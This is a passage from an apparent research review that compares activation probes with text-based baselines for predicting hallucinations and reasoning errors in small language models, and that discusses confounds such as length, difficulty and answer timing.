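Vijayvargiya and Lokesh also checked whether the Critic merely detects values missing from the conversation. A simple text match scored only 0.670, partly because about half of the invented values appear in the dialogue. They did not control for which detail the model filled in. If the simulated users usually mention dates last, a detector could flag dates without using the conversation.

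Controlling for length also doesn't show whether a detector will work on new tasks. On unfamiliar tools, the Critic still scored 0.925 with Qwen3-4B, but a version built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 0.926 to 0.649.

### What activations add to the question

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, credits a probe only with its margin in accuracy over the best of four baselines that predict from the question. The baselines use the question's words, features such as its length and any year it mentions, its subject area, and its expected difficulty. The probe reads activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything, so the answer's text can't influence it.

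Qwen3-1.7B's activations added essentially nothing to the baseline for predicting correct answers. On 784 questions that Kazei compiled, the probe beat the baseline by 2.4 percentage points, but on the 153 of them about obscure facts, it trailed it by 2.5 points. A small positive margin is likely even with no signal, because the probe uses the best of 29 layers and the baseline is the best of only four.

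Larger margins appeared on PopQA and TriviaQA, in samples where half the answers were correct.

| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.8 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, without refusals | 20.8 | 17.7 |

Llama's probe also transferred. Its lead over always guessing the more common label averaged 18.9 points on the dataset it was trained on and 15.2 points on the others. The probes for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B lost their whole lead on the other datasets. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model. Kazei suggests that the cause is a stage of Llama's training that taught the model to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly.

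The 20-point margins are among the better evidence that activations contain information that a question's wording does not. But the baselines are simple, as Kazei acknowledges. A classifier based on word counts can't detect that a name is obscure unless the name appeared in its training questions, and a stronger text encoder, like the one Seo and colleagues used, might shrink the margins. The probe also can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, because it uses activations from before the model answers.

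The same study shows how a probe can detect the form of the coming answer. Probes separated upcoming refusals from wrong answers by 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points for Gemma. For Qwen, the probe's direction corresponds most closely to the word "as", and nearly all of the model's refusals begin with "As of my knowledge cutoff". In a test that counts refusals as hallucinations, such a probe could raise its score by predicting an opening phrase.

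### Mathematical reasoning after regression

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) used much more data. Two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, attempted about 36,000 hard mathematics problems at least four times each. A probe then used the activations during the written reasoning to predict whether the final answer was correct.

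The researchers regressed five variables out of the probe's score: the length of the reasoning, the problem's difficulty rating, the problem's source, the length of the answer, and whether the answer was a number. They also trained a text baseline on eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checks or abandons a step.

| Detector | AUROC, 4B | AUROC, 8B |
|---|---|---|
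| Probe | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Probe after regression | 0.729 | 0.722 |
| Text baseline | 0.778 | 0.773 |

Almost three quarters of the probe's lead over chance remained after the regression. Stratification gives a similar result. When choosing which layers to read, the researchers computed AUROC within groups of similar difficulty, using activations from the middle of the reasoning. The best layer scored 0.726 for the smaller model and 0.712 for the larger one. If the researchers fitted the regression to correct and incorrect attempts together, it would have removed some real signal too, as it did for the flagging detector.

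However, the surviving signal may also be detectable from the text. Most of the eleven text features are not among the five controls, and the text baseline came within 0.04 of the full probe. Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance to credit the activations only if the probe led by at least 0.05. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised AUROC by about 0.04 for both models, so the activations contain something that these features miss, though a better text-based method might find it too.

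The probes did worse at finding where the reasoning failed. To locate a failure, the researchers restarted the model from different points in a wrong attempt and counted how often it still reached the right answer. In some attempts, the success rate dropped to 10% or less partway through and never recovered. The probes had to find the step where this drop happened.

These steps typically come 70% to 75% of the way through the reasoning. A rule that always points to the same fraction of the reasoning came within two steps of the target in 46.9% of 2,289 cases. A probe trained to find these steps reached 46.3% in the better of two training setups and beat the rule in none of ten runs. Averaging five such probes beat the rule by 2.6 points in one setup and showed no clear lead in the other. For the larger model, the researchers tested only a different kind of probe, which scored 42.9% against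 50.3% for the rule.

In about a third of cases, either the probe or the rule was right, but not both, so the probe was not simply copying the rule. The targets are noisy because they rest on only 8 or 16 restarts per point. An error in locating the activations also meant that, for about half of the attempts, the activations recorded for the final step came from an earlier one. Position is a hard baseline to beat in this task, but a probe with better data might beat it.

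Neither the regression nor the difficulty groups can fully control for difficulty, because a published rating doesn't capture what makes a particular problem hard for a particular model. Comparing attempts at the same problem would fully control for it.

### Two answers to the same question

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* makes this comparison for Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same layers four times for each token. The main task was a set of logic puzzles, each with a few facts and rules and a statement to classify as true, false or unknown. The model answered each puzzle four times.

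Two confounds affected the study's first tests. A probe read the reasoning up to the line that gives the final answer, but 56% of the answers to one set of puzzles had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe could have been checking a finished answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the token limit tied the labels to length. The grader marked 61% of answers correct with a limit of 224 tokens, compared with 94% of the answers it could read with a limit of 448. Many of the original "errors" were answers cut off by the limit, and length alone predicted the labels in the first GSM8K test with an AUROC of 0.687.

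The later tests on the logic puzzles use only the first 48 tokens of each answer, so every answer contributes the same amount of text from the same position. They exclude answers that state a conclusion within those tokens. On 1,164 new puzzles, the activations had an AUROC of 0.683, and a baseline that combined token probabilities with six facts about the question had 0.681. Together they reached 0.734, but the 95% interval for the gain of 0.053 over the baseline just included zero. By this measure, it is unclear whether the activations add any information beyond the puzzle's difficulty.

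Comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same puzzle gives a clearer result. In the 73 pairs held out from training, the baseline ranked the correct answer higher 52% of the time, which is close to chance, as expected when both answers share the same question features. The probe did so 74% of the time. The table also gives results for larger and different sets of pairs.

| Test | Pairs | Correct answer ranked higher | 95% interval |
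|---|---|---|---|
| New puzzles, held-out pairs | 73 | 74% | 64–83% |
| New puzzles, all pairs | 237 | 71% | 65–77% |
| Earlier puzzles, all pairs | 209 | 68% | 60–76% |
| GSM8K | 253 | 53% | 45–61% |
| New puzzles, a related model | 102 | 57% | 46–67% |

The question's topic and difficulty, and the amount and position of the text read, cannot explain the result in the first three rows. However, only 59 of the 735 usable held-out answers were wrong, so the 73 pairs come from just 43 puzzles. The finding applies to puzzles that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong.

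The probe seems to detect early signs that an answer will finish soon. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the incorrect answer stated its conclusion earlier than the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the others. Nearly all the answers stated their conclusion after the 48 tokens, so the probe was not detecting the conclusion itself. The second group has only 52 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 7 points, so this check could have missed a weaker signal unrelated to timing. The check was also run after the main result was known.

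If hurrying causes the errors, the probe detects a cause of error, and an operator could use it to stop an answer early and try again. But the probe would be detecting haste rather than a false conclusion, and its signal might disappear if the prompt made the model reason at a fixed length. The GSM8K result fits this explanation, since neither timing (AUROC 0.53) nor the probe did much to separate right from wrong answers there.

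The signal can also be found without access to activations. A classifier that used only word frequencies in the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the held-out pairs correctly and 76% of all 237, compared with the probe's 74% and 71%. A fine-tuned language model, DeBERTa, reached 72% on the held-out pairs. The probe did beat another text-based method, which used a small Qwen model, so not every such method matches the probe. Still, the best evidence for a signal within questions doesn't show that activations reveal more than the words do.

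The comparison also doesn't control for which option each answer is heading towards. If the model chooses "unknown" too readily, a probe or a word counter could rank many pairs correctly by recognising answers that are heading towards "unknown".

HARP also ranked answers to the same question better than chance, using ordinary questions rather than puzzles. But it scores whole answers, which can differ in length and wording, so the result controls for the question but not for the form of the answer.

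### Probes that transfer from long texts

Good performance on a second dataset can also show that a detector doesn't depend on the first dataset's correlates. Researchers from MATS, an AI safety training programme, trained linear probes to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers, using web search to label the tokens in each invented item. On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. They beat the other methods across four model families and on short questions. Although the training labels covered only invented items, the probes could also detect incorrect answers.

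The probe's transfer to short questions is evidence against position and length as the main source of the signal, since a probe that flagged whatever came late in a long text would gain little from doing so on a one-line answer. Topic is harder to rule out. A model is more likely to invent details in a biography of an obscure person and to get short questions about that person wrong, so a probe that detected obscurity would succeed at both tasks. The type of item is another possible confound if models invent citations more often than place names. The probe's lead of 0.19 over semantic entropy doesn't settle whether topic or item type explains the signal, because semantic entropy is a competing detector and not a baseline that uses only these variables.

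Earlier probes transferred badly. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* trained probes on three tasks in which a model writes from supplied text. The probes worked well on the kind of data they were trained on but poorly on the other tasks. Probes trained on errors that people had edited into a text also did poorly on errors the model made itself. These results agree with the near-chance transfer between RAGTruth's tasks. The newer probes may succeed partly because they were trained on errors that models made in their own long answers, but the studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

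The choice of model doesn't predict transfer in any simple way. In Kazei's tests, a Llama model kept most of its signal on new datasets and a Qwen model kept none, but the Latent Critic held up on new tools with Qwen and largely failed with Llama. The detector's training also matters. For Qwen3-4B, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh found that a linear probe on the unmodified activations fell from 0.782 to 0.616 on the new tools, while one on activations altered by the Critic fell only from 0.944 to 0.915.
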